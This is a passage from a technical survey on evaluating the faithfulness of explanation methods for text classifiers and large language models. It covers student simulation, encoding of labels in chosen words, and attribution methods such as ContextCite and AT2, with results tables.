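| Gradient, one span | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Attention, top words | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Attention, one span | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Attention was clearly better on SST, somewhat better on AG News, and slightly worse on MultiRC. On Evidence Inference, its best score ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 over repeated runs, so its lead there is weak evidence that it is better. The table has no row for randomly chosen words. Treviso and Martins's results suggest that random words would have scored high on AG News, although their version of the task was easier.

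The human study does include a random baseline. Three people labelled each of 100 texts per dataset, and the majority label was used. On film reviews, that label was right 92% of the time with FRESH's best spans and 84% with random spans of the same length. The difference was larger with scattered words, 87% against 65%. On MultiRC, FRESH's spans gave 69% and random ones 65%, while passages highlighted by human annotators gave 87%. A long, readable excerpt helps people even when it is chosen at random.

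Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this design on texts from unfamiliar domains in 2022. They found that classifiers restricted to chosen words performed about as well on these texts as classifiers trained on full texts. However, sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were often better on the unfamiliar texts than on familiar ones. They considered this misleading and recommended comparing every score with that of random words. In the 2023 study of REGEX, a training method meant to make explanations more faithful, DeepLIFT and gradient-scaled attention did best. Raw attention weights are therefore not always the best source of words for a new classifier.

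### Explanations as lessons for a student

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, test whether explanations of a classifier's predictions help a student model learn to imitate that classifier, the teacher. The student is trained on texts, the teacher's predictions and the chosen words, then predicts the teacher's output for new texts from the text alone. Its simulation accuracy is the share of new texts on which it agrees with the teacher. The benefit of an explanation method is the gain in this accuracy over a student trained without explanations.

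The student can use the chosen words in two ways. In attention regularisation, a penalty pushes the student's attention towards the words the explainer chose. In multitask learning, the student predicts the chosen words as a second task alongside the label. Pruthi and colleagues first tested both on words that human experts had marked in film reviews. With 600 training reviews, attention regularisation raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while multitask learning needed more examples to help. Accuracy fell as they randomly removed more of the experts' marks, so the student's accuracy reflects the quality of an explanation at least in this simple sense.

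The main experiment used a BERT teacher trained on IMDb. Each explainer passed its top 10% of tokens to a student model. The LSTM student has no attention layer. "Label code" in the table is a deliberately worthless explainer that marks the first 10% of tokens if the prediction is positive and the next 10% if it is negative. The figures are simulation accuracies in percent.

| Explanations in training | BERT student, attention regularisation, 1,000 texts | BERT student, multitask, 4,000 texts | LSTM student, multitask, 4,000 texts | LSTM student, multitask, 8,000 texts |
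|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Label code | 82.8 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Pruthi and colleagues found that attention was the most useful explanation for BERT students, while LIME gave almost no benefit. The LSTM student, which has no attention to adjust, also did well with the words that attention picked out. This suggests that attention's advantage is not only due to a training method that works on the student's attention.

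Their data also don't support their claim that worthless explanations never beat the control. With 4,000 texts, the label code raised the LSTM student from 71.1% to 77.4%, slightly more than LIME did, and random words raised it to 75.8%. Most of the seven-point gain from attention at that size could therefore come from having any second task. With 8,000 texts, the label code added 0.6 points and attention added 3.2, which is better evidence for attention.

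The ranking was reversed for the same teacher on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. LIME beat attention on both, scoring 0.06 against 0.11 on sufficiency, where lower is better, and 0.32 against 0.28 on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Pruthi and colleagues attribute LIME's lead to the altered texts it trains on. The two explainers also chose very different words, sharing 15% of tokens, compared with 10% expected for two random lists.

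A student benefits from an explanation only if it can learn the pattern behind the chosen words. Attention weights come from a single pass through the teacher and may follow regular patterns across texts. LIME's sampling noise could make its choices harder to learn even when they reflect the teacher's behaviour well. Attention's lead may therefore be partly due to how regular its choices are. Nobody has separated the effect of regularity in this experiment from the effect of how well the choices reflect the teacher's behaviour.

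Human students showed no such lead. Thirty crowdworkers, divided into three groups, studied 40 reviews with the teacher's predictions and one kind of explanation, then guessed what the teacher would predict for 20 new reviews. The teacher had misclassified half of the reviews, so that people couldn't succeed just by judging the sentiment correctly. Average accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random words, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

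*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) made this idea a training goal by optimising explanations for how well they teach a student. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied the test to question answering and compared it with a judge that reads an explanation and immediately predicts the model's answers. For explanations that put word scores into sentence templates, the student's gains had weak or negative rank correlations with the judge's, so an explanation that helps a reader with one case may teach a student nothing about other cases.

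### Choices that give away the label

Pruthi and colleagues withhold explanations at test time because the choice of words can itself reveal the prediction, a problem called encoding. Suppose that every review in a dataset contains both "the" and "a", and that an explainer always picks "the" when the prediction is positive and "a" when it is negative. A new reader can learn this rule from a few examples and then recover every prediction. CSR is then 100%, even though the chosen words give no information about the film or what the classifier relied on.

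The same trick would work on FRESH. Its second classifier would predict perfectly from a single "the" or "a" per review, and that word would count as a faithful explanation because the classifier saw nothing else. The trick works less well on the original classifier, which was trained before the explainer adopted its rule. If that classifier gives "the" and "a" the same label when they stand alone, and half of the predictions are positive, post-hoc accuracy is 50%. Using a new classifier or a person therefore avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it creates an opportunity to encode the label in the choice of words.

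Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make the idea exact. An explanation gives the reader two facts: these words occur in the text, and the explainer picked them. Let v be a set of positions, x_v the words there, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the explainer picks v. An explainer encodes if, for some explanations that it gives with positive probability, the label y and E_v are still dependent once x_v is known:

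y ⊥̸ E_v | x_v = a.

In the example, knowing that "the" occurs leaves the probability of a positive label at one half. Knowing that the explainer picked it raises the probability to one. If an explainer doesn't encode, knowing that it picked a word adds no information about the label beyond the word's presence, so the reader needs to consider only the words themselves.

Under this definition, sensible explainers can encode too. Suppose some reviews each contain one "great" and one "dull", but something else in the text determines the classifier's prediction. LIME, asked to support the predicted class, might return "great" for the positive predictions and "dull" for the negative ones. Both choices are reasonable, since each word supported the prediction. But the reader can tell the prediction from the word LIME picked without seeing what determined it. Attention could choose the same word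 in both cases and score much lower. If someone ran LIME in Treviso and Martins's game and it beat attention, part of its lead could come from this effect.

Encoding becomes a serious risk when the explainer and the reader train together. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied such methods, including L2X. Both networks are rewarded when the reader predicts correctly, so the explainer can classify the input itself and encode the answer in its choice of positions. They prove that one chosen feature is enough to encode the label if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. With ten classes, for example, the explainer can assign one position to each class.

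Their clearest demonstration uses images of handwritten digits. L2X chose a single pixel from each image, and the classifier trained with it named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. A classifier that hadn't been trained with L2X got 11.4% from the same pixels, about what guessing would give. These experiments covered images and synthetic data, not text. The post-hoc accuracy that Chen and colleagues reported for L2X on film reviews came from the original classifier, which could not have learned to infer the label from L2X's choice of words.

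### A warning from inference pairs

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a reader together. As precautions, they barred stopwords such as "the" and "a" from the chosen words and added a term that pushed the explainer to reproduce the classifier's internal state. They also gradually reduced how often the explainer saw the classifier's prediction during training, down to 20% of the time. The table gives CSR on the 200 texts per dataset that people also read.

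| Explainer | IMDB: machine reader | IMDB: people | SNLI: machine reader | SNLI: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attention | 93.00 | 89.25 | 76.50 | 72.00 |
| Jointly trained | 98.50 | 96.75 | 93.50 | 58.00 |

On IMDB, the joint explainer needed 2.7 words on average and beat attention with both the classifier and the human readers. On SNLI, it raised the classifier's score by 17 points and lowered the human score by 14. The annotators marked themselves unsure on 65% of its examples, compared with 25% for attention. The experiment excluded neutral pairs, leaving two possible labels, so a score of 58% isn't far from guessing.

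The explainer and its reader had most likely developed a private code. But the words might instead reflect real statistical patterns in SNLI that people don't recognise, which a machine reader could use without any code. Treviso and Martins say only that this task seems to need more sophisticated explainers.

They checked for trivial codes by measuring the entropy of the chosen words over the validation set. Low entropy means that the explainer keeps reusing a few words. On IMDB, entropy was 6.05 for the joint explainer and 9.38 for attention, which suggests a trivial code, yet people understood the joint explainer's words very well. On SNLI, entropy was 9.81 for the joint explainer and 9.76 for attention, which suggests no such code, yet people failed to understand the joint explainer's words. Entropy was therefore misleading on both datasets. Film reviews share a small vocabulary of strong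 words such as "great", so an explainer can repeat words without using a code, and a code can use many different words.

The machine reader matched the classifier more often when the explainer had access to the classifier's prediction in training. Its validation CSR on SNLI was 80.74% with no access, 93.44% with access 20% of the time, and 97.49% with full access. The reader's accuracy against the correct labels rose much less, from 72.38% to 77.23%, so the extra access mostly helped it repeat the classifier's answers, including the mistakes.

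### Readers that cannot learn the code

Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which trains the reader to predict the label from a random subset of the input features, keeping each feature with probability one half. This training doesn't use the explainer's choices, so the reader can't learn patterns in them. The word "the" would appear about equally often in positive and negative reviews, so "the" alone would not help the reader predict the label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) recommends a reader of this kind over retraining one for each explainer, which takes more computation and can, as in ROAR, raise an explainer's score because of the locations of the features it removes.

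L2X's 11.4% on the digits was measured with an EVAL-X classifier. Jethani and colleagues then trained a new explainer, REAL-X, using a classifier of the same type. REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own classifier and still scored 86.7% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked four methods by how well the chosen parts of chest X-rays supported a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, and L2X had the worst, 3.57.

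Random masking causes a problem in long texts that doesn't arise in small synthetic examples. In a 200-word review, it leaves about 100 words visible and practically never as few as ten. EVAL-X would then evaluate short explanations on inputs unlike its training data, which is the problem a new classifier was supposed to avoid. Varying the share of hidden words in training from none to all, as Madsen and colleagues did with RoBERTa, should reduce this problem.

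EVAL-X also misses some encoding, because an explainer can reveal the prediction and still pick words that are informative on their own. Hsia and colleagues built explanations from the words most associated with the predicted label, using only the classifier's predictions. With ten such words per film review, EVAL-X reached an accuracy of 83.7%, too high to be flagged as encoding.

Puli and colleagues explain why with a small example. Let a, b and c be fair coin tosses. The label copies a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and copies b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. One explainer shows whichever of a and b is relevant but hides c. This encodes, because the choice between a and b reveals c. The EVAL-X reader doesn't know how the explainer chose, so it expects the label to match the visible toss with probability

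½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7.

The label actually matches 90% of the time, which gives an average log-probability of 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.44. An explainer that always shows *a* doesn't encode but scores only −0.61, so EVAL-X ranks the encoding explainer higher. An explainer that shows *c* together with the relevant toss scores highest, at −0.33. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, an encoding explainer never gets the best possible EVAL-X score. But this guarantee helps little when explanations must be short, because a length limit can exclude the best one.

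They also prove that ROAR and FRESH can give their best scores to explainers that encode. They describe FRESH as predicting from the unselected words, whereas Jain and colleagues train it on the selected ones. The explainer that picks "the" or "a" shows that the original version is also vulnerable.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × average I(E_v ; y | x_v = a).

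I is the mutual information between the label and the fact that the explainer picked v, given the words at v. It is zero exactly when the explainer doesn't encode. With a large enough α, every explainer that encodes scores below every one that doesn't. Puli and colleagues used α = 20. If the estimates are accurate and the two labels are equally common, an explainer that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69, so a lower score indicates encoding. Accurate estimates are hard to get, because both terms come from trained models and a large α magnifies errors in the second term.

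Their test on text used artificial reviews of the form "My day was … and the movie was …", with an adjective in each gap. The next sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, to classify the sentiment and list every word it had relied on. These explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, far below the threshold. On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. A person shown only that adjective, such as "hollow", would guess the sentiment correctly but would not learn that the last sentence could have reversed it.

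Neither group measured encoding by LIME, Anchors or attention weights on text. The nearest evidence is *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024), which tested methods including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a version of SHAP on artificial logic problems. These methods rarely encoded on the simplest problems, but their masks consistently carried information about the hidden inputs on problems built around an exclusive-or, where the effect of one input depends on another.

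## Attention and perturbation methods on large language models

Most of the classifiers in the earlier experiments were small enough to run thousands of times per text, and experimenters could read their attention weights. Experimenters can often do neither with large language models, which generate text one token at a time. The open model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each token it generates comes with 1,024 rows of attention weights, compared with 144 for the standard BERT model. Inputs can be whole articles, and the answer may be several sentences instead of a label from a fixed set. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) points out that the papers that introduced the established explainers demonstrated them on closed-ended tasks such as text classification.

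Perturbation methods explain a model by altering its input, and the computation this takes looked like their biggest obstacle on large language models. *AtMan* (2023) called LIME and SHAP impractical for these models because they would need several hundred thousand runs, but a year later a method closely related to LIME needed only 32.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set out to find which parts of a supplied document led a model to generate a particular answer. Their method treats each sentence of the document as LIME treats a word:

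1. It keeps each sentence with probability 1/2 and deletes the others, and repeats this n times (32 to 256 in the experiments).
2. For each shortened document v, it computes f(v), the probability that the model would generate its original answer word for word.
3. It converts this probability to g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))], which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. It uses the lasso to fit a sparse linear model that predicts g(v) from which sentences are present. The coefficients are the scores.

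Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives all the altered copies equal weight, so its linear model describes the effect of removing any set of sentences, large or small. It can also explain a single statement within an answer by using the probability of that statement given the text the language model generated before it.

A small number of copies can be enough because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a document of 98 sentences, and two of those sentences accounted for most of the effect on the answer. In theory, the number of copies needed grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of relevant sentences and d is the total. Going from 100 sentences to 200 therefore raises the number of copies by only about 15% if k stays the same.

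One of the two tests Cohen-Wang and colleagues used is the *top-k drop*, the fall in the log-probability of the original answer when the k highest-scored sentences are removed. It resembles comprehensiveness, but the logarithm matters because any particular long answer has a tiny probability. A fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ is a negligible difference in probability, but it is a thousandfold decrease and gives a top-k drop of 6.9.

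The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) checks all the scores, not just the highest. It adds up the scores of the sentences that remain in each randomly shortened document, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer. Suppose sentences A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 1:

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
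| A | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.1 |

The two orders differ only in the bottom two places, and the LDS is 0.8.

The experiments covered Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and a news summarisation dataset, with up to 1,000 examples per dataset. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat averaged attention, gradients, sentence similarity and leave-one-out. It could not beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out finds the best single sentence by definition. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Attention rollout and two other gradient scores did worse than ContextCite.

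These tests favour ContextCite, which learns from shortened documents, just as removal tests favour LIME. The attention baseline was also at a disadvantage because it added up the attention on all the tokens in a sentence, so a long sentence could outrank a short one that got more attention per token.

Results for sentences may not carry over to words. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words on a reading comprehension dataset, ContextCite still matched or beat the baselines, but its LDS was lower. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, so a linear model fits less well.

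Studies also disagree on which perturbation method works best. In the ContextCite experiments, weighting the copies equally identified more influential sentences than using SHAP's weights, especially with few copies. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reported the opposite for another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the three segments that SHAP ranked highest lowered the answer's average log-likelihood by 0.879, compared with 0.802 for ContextCite's top three and 0.107 for three random segments. In a second comparison, the drops were 0.992, 0.719 and 0.269, respectively.

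ContextCite handles repeated information poorly. If three sentences give the same date, the answer changes only when all three are missing, which a linear model can't represent. Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John.

### Learned coefficients for attention heads

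There are two possible reasons why averaged attention did badly on Phi-3-mini. The weights may not contain the information, or averaging over all the heads may bury it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, provide evidence on this by replacing the average with a weighted sum. Their method, AT2, gives source i (a sentence or token) the score

scoreᵢ = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(i),

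where Aₗₕ(i) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to source i, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₗₕ is a learned coefficient for that head. The coefficients start out equal, which is the same as plain averaging. Training then adjusts them so that the scores predict what happens to the answer's probability when random parts of the input are missing. After training, AT2 uses the same coefficients for every new text.

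An invented model with two heads shows what this can change. Only sentence A contains the answer.

| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Head 1 − 0.1 × head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The plain average ranks C first because head 2 gives it so much attention. The weighted sum uses the same attention weights, but head 2 contributes almost nothing to it, so A ranks first.

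The evaluation measured the top-5 drop and the LDS on 400 examples from each dataset. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It performed about as well as ContextCite's regression did with a substantial number of removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did badly. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 also did well at tracing a reasoning model's final answer back to its intermediate reasoning.

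AT2 could have kept plain averaging, so its improvement must come from combining the same attention weights differently. On these models, then, the attention weights contained much of the information about which sources matter, but averaging combined it badly. AT2 learns its coefficients from removal experiments, however, so this result does not show that raw attention is better than perturbation.

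AT2 also doesn't account for the effect of each token's value vector, which attention weights leave out. It multiplies each weight by a constant for the head, so it has to rely on heads whose attention happens to track influence. AT2 would give such a head a large coefficient even if the head didn't affect the answer. The large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so a developer has to learn the coefficients again for each model.

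*Citation Failure* (2025) independently tested AT2 as a way to find citations for a model's answers. AT2 and another attention-based method, QR, scored highest on datasets used to test transfer, but a retrieval method mostly did better on the study's own benchmark. Results for attention varied by model and got worse when the context included reasoning tokens. A good citation supports the answer, whereas ContextCite and AT2 are designed to find the text that caused it, which can be a different sentence.

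### Cost and access

| Method | Access needed | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | attention weights | almost nothing if the weights are saved |
| AT2 | attention weights, after 64,000 training passes | less than half a forward pass |
| Gradients | the model's parameters | at least one backward pass |
| ContextCite | probability of the original answer | 32 or more forward passes |
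| Anchors | the predicted label | depends on the search |

Training AT2 takes 64,000 passes, from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each. ContextCite would use the same number to explain 2,000 answers, so AT2 saves computation only for someone who needs more than 2,000 explanations. ContextCite can run its passes in parallel and reuse them to explain other statements in the same answer.

Attention weights may not be readily available even on an open model, because fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full attention matrix. AT2 therefore has to recompute the rows it needs, and the time in the table includes that step.

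Perturbation methods are still slow on very long inputs. *TracLLM* (2025) developed one for contexts of thousands to millions of tokens, after finding that gradient methods did worse. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that TracLLM still takes hundreds of seconds to trace one answer.

If a company offers a model only through an online service, users can't read its attention or compute its gradients, so they can't use AT2 or plain averaging. Perturbation may still work, depending on what the service returns. ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer under a changed input, which a service doesn't provide if it reports probabilities only for newly generated text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences, and distinguishes "gray-box" from "black-box" versions by how they obtain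 the number that LIME's regression predicts.

LIME and Anchors can both explain a classification when a language model service returns only a label. LIME can assign each perturbed input a 1 if the label stays the same and a 0 if it changes, but it then can't detect changes in confidence. Anchors needs only the label, so it loses no information. Both methods become noisier if the service gives different labels for the same input.

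### Language models as classifiers

The top-k drop measures how far the log-probability of an output falls, not whether a classifier's label changes. If removing some words lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.60, the log-probability drops by 0.50 but the label stays the same. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 is a drop of only 0.20, but it changes the label when there are two classes. We therefore can't infer from ContextCite's lead over attention on generated answers which would have the higher post-hoc accuracy on a classifier.

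AT2 also has difficulty when the answer is a one-token label, because its attention weights are the same for every label. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the general problem that a model choosing between "cat" and "dog" is likely to attend to tokens relevant to both. LIME can explain each label separately.

Direct comparisons of LIME and attention on language models used as classifiers are scarce. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) attributes the lack of research on SHAP in this setting largely to the number of runs it requires. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Inference*, found a way to get some of these runs almost for free. In a decoder-only model, each position can use only the tokens up to that point, so the classifier's output after each word is a prediction from a shortened text. The simplest version of their method scores word i as

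φᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁,

where pᵢ is the raw score for the class after word i. For "not bad", an invented classifier might output 0 before any words, −1 after "not" and +1 after "bad". The method then gives "not" a score of −1 and "bad" a score of +2, which shows how much the result depends on word order. A more expensive version repeats the process on randomly masked copies and fits a regression like SHAP's.

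Kariyappa and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B, trained for seven sentiment, inference and news classification tasks. They report that it did significantly better than earlier methods in perturbation tests. This supports using shortened inputs to explain language-model classifiers, but it is not a result for LIME itself.

*ICE* (2026) compared attention with gradients on seven language models and four English classification datasets. Its win rate measures how often an explanation beats random choices, so 50% is chance. For GPT-2, attention had win rates of 60.6% on SST-2, 44.0% on IMDB, 64.0% on e-SNLI and 70.8% on AG News. When the test deleted words, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explainer scored below 50%, and most of these used gradients. Deletion gave higher win rates than the other removal method on the short SST-2 texts, but lower ones on IMDB for most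 models. On e-SNLI, agreement with human highlights was almost uncorrelated with faithfulness for the three models tested.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compared attention rollout, SHAP and integrated gradients on sentiment predictions only by inspecting examples, so its findings are judgements of plausibility. Rollout often emphasised punctuation, stopwords and the classification token. SHAP found relevant words but looked noisy, and integrated gradients gave the clearest explanations.

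Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, 2026) came closer to making predictions from the chosen text alone. They measured how much of the accuracy gained from a full context remains when the model sees only the top k segments, and how much is lost when those segments are removed. Their benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The table shows both shares for Llama 3 8B, and higher is better.

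| Method | Top 1 kept: gain retained | Top 1 removed: gain lost | Top 3 kept: gain retained | Top 3 removed: gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| AttriBoT (approximate leave-one-out) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

These figures look too noisy to rank the methods. For TracLLM, removing three segments reduced accuracy less than removing one. All the figures except TokenShapley's are multiples of one eighth after rounding, which suggests that the full context added very little accuracy. The comparison also has no attention baseline, and its target is the correct answer rather than the model's prediction.

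Trinh and colleagues then trained the model on some of the facts in the contexts and explained its answers again. The rankings from before and after this training overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat this instability as a failure, which is reasonable if the user wants to find text that supports an answer. But if the model no longer depends on a passage because it learned the fact in training, a faithful explanation should give that passage a lower score.
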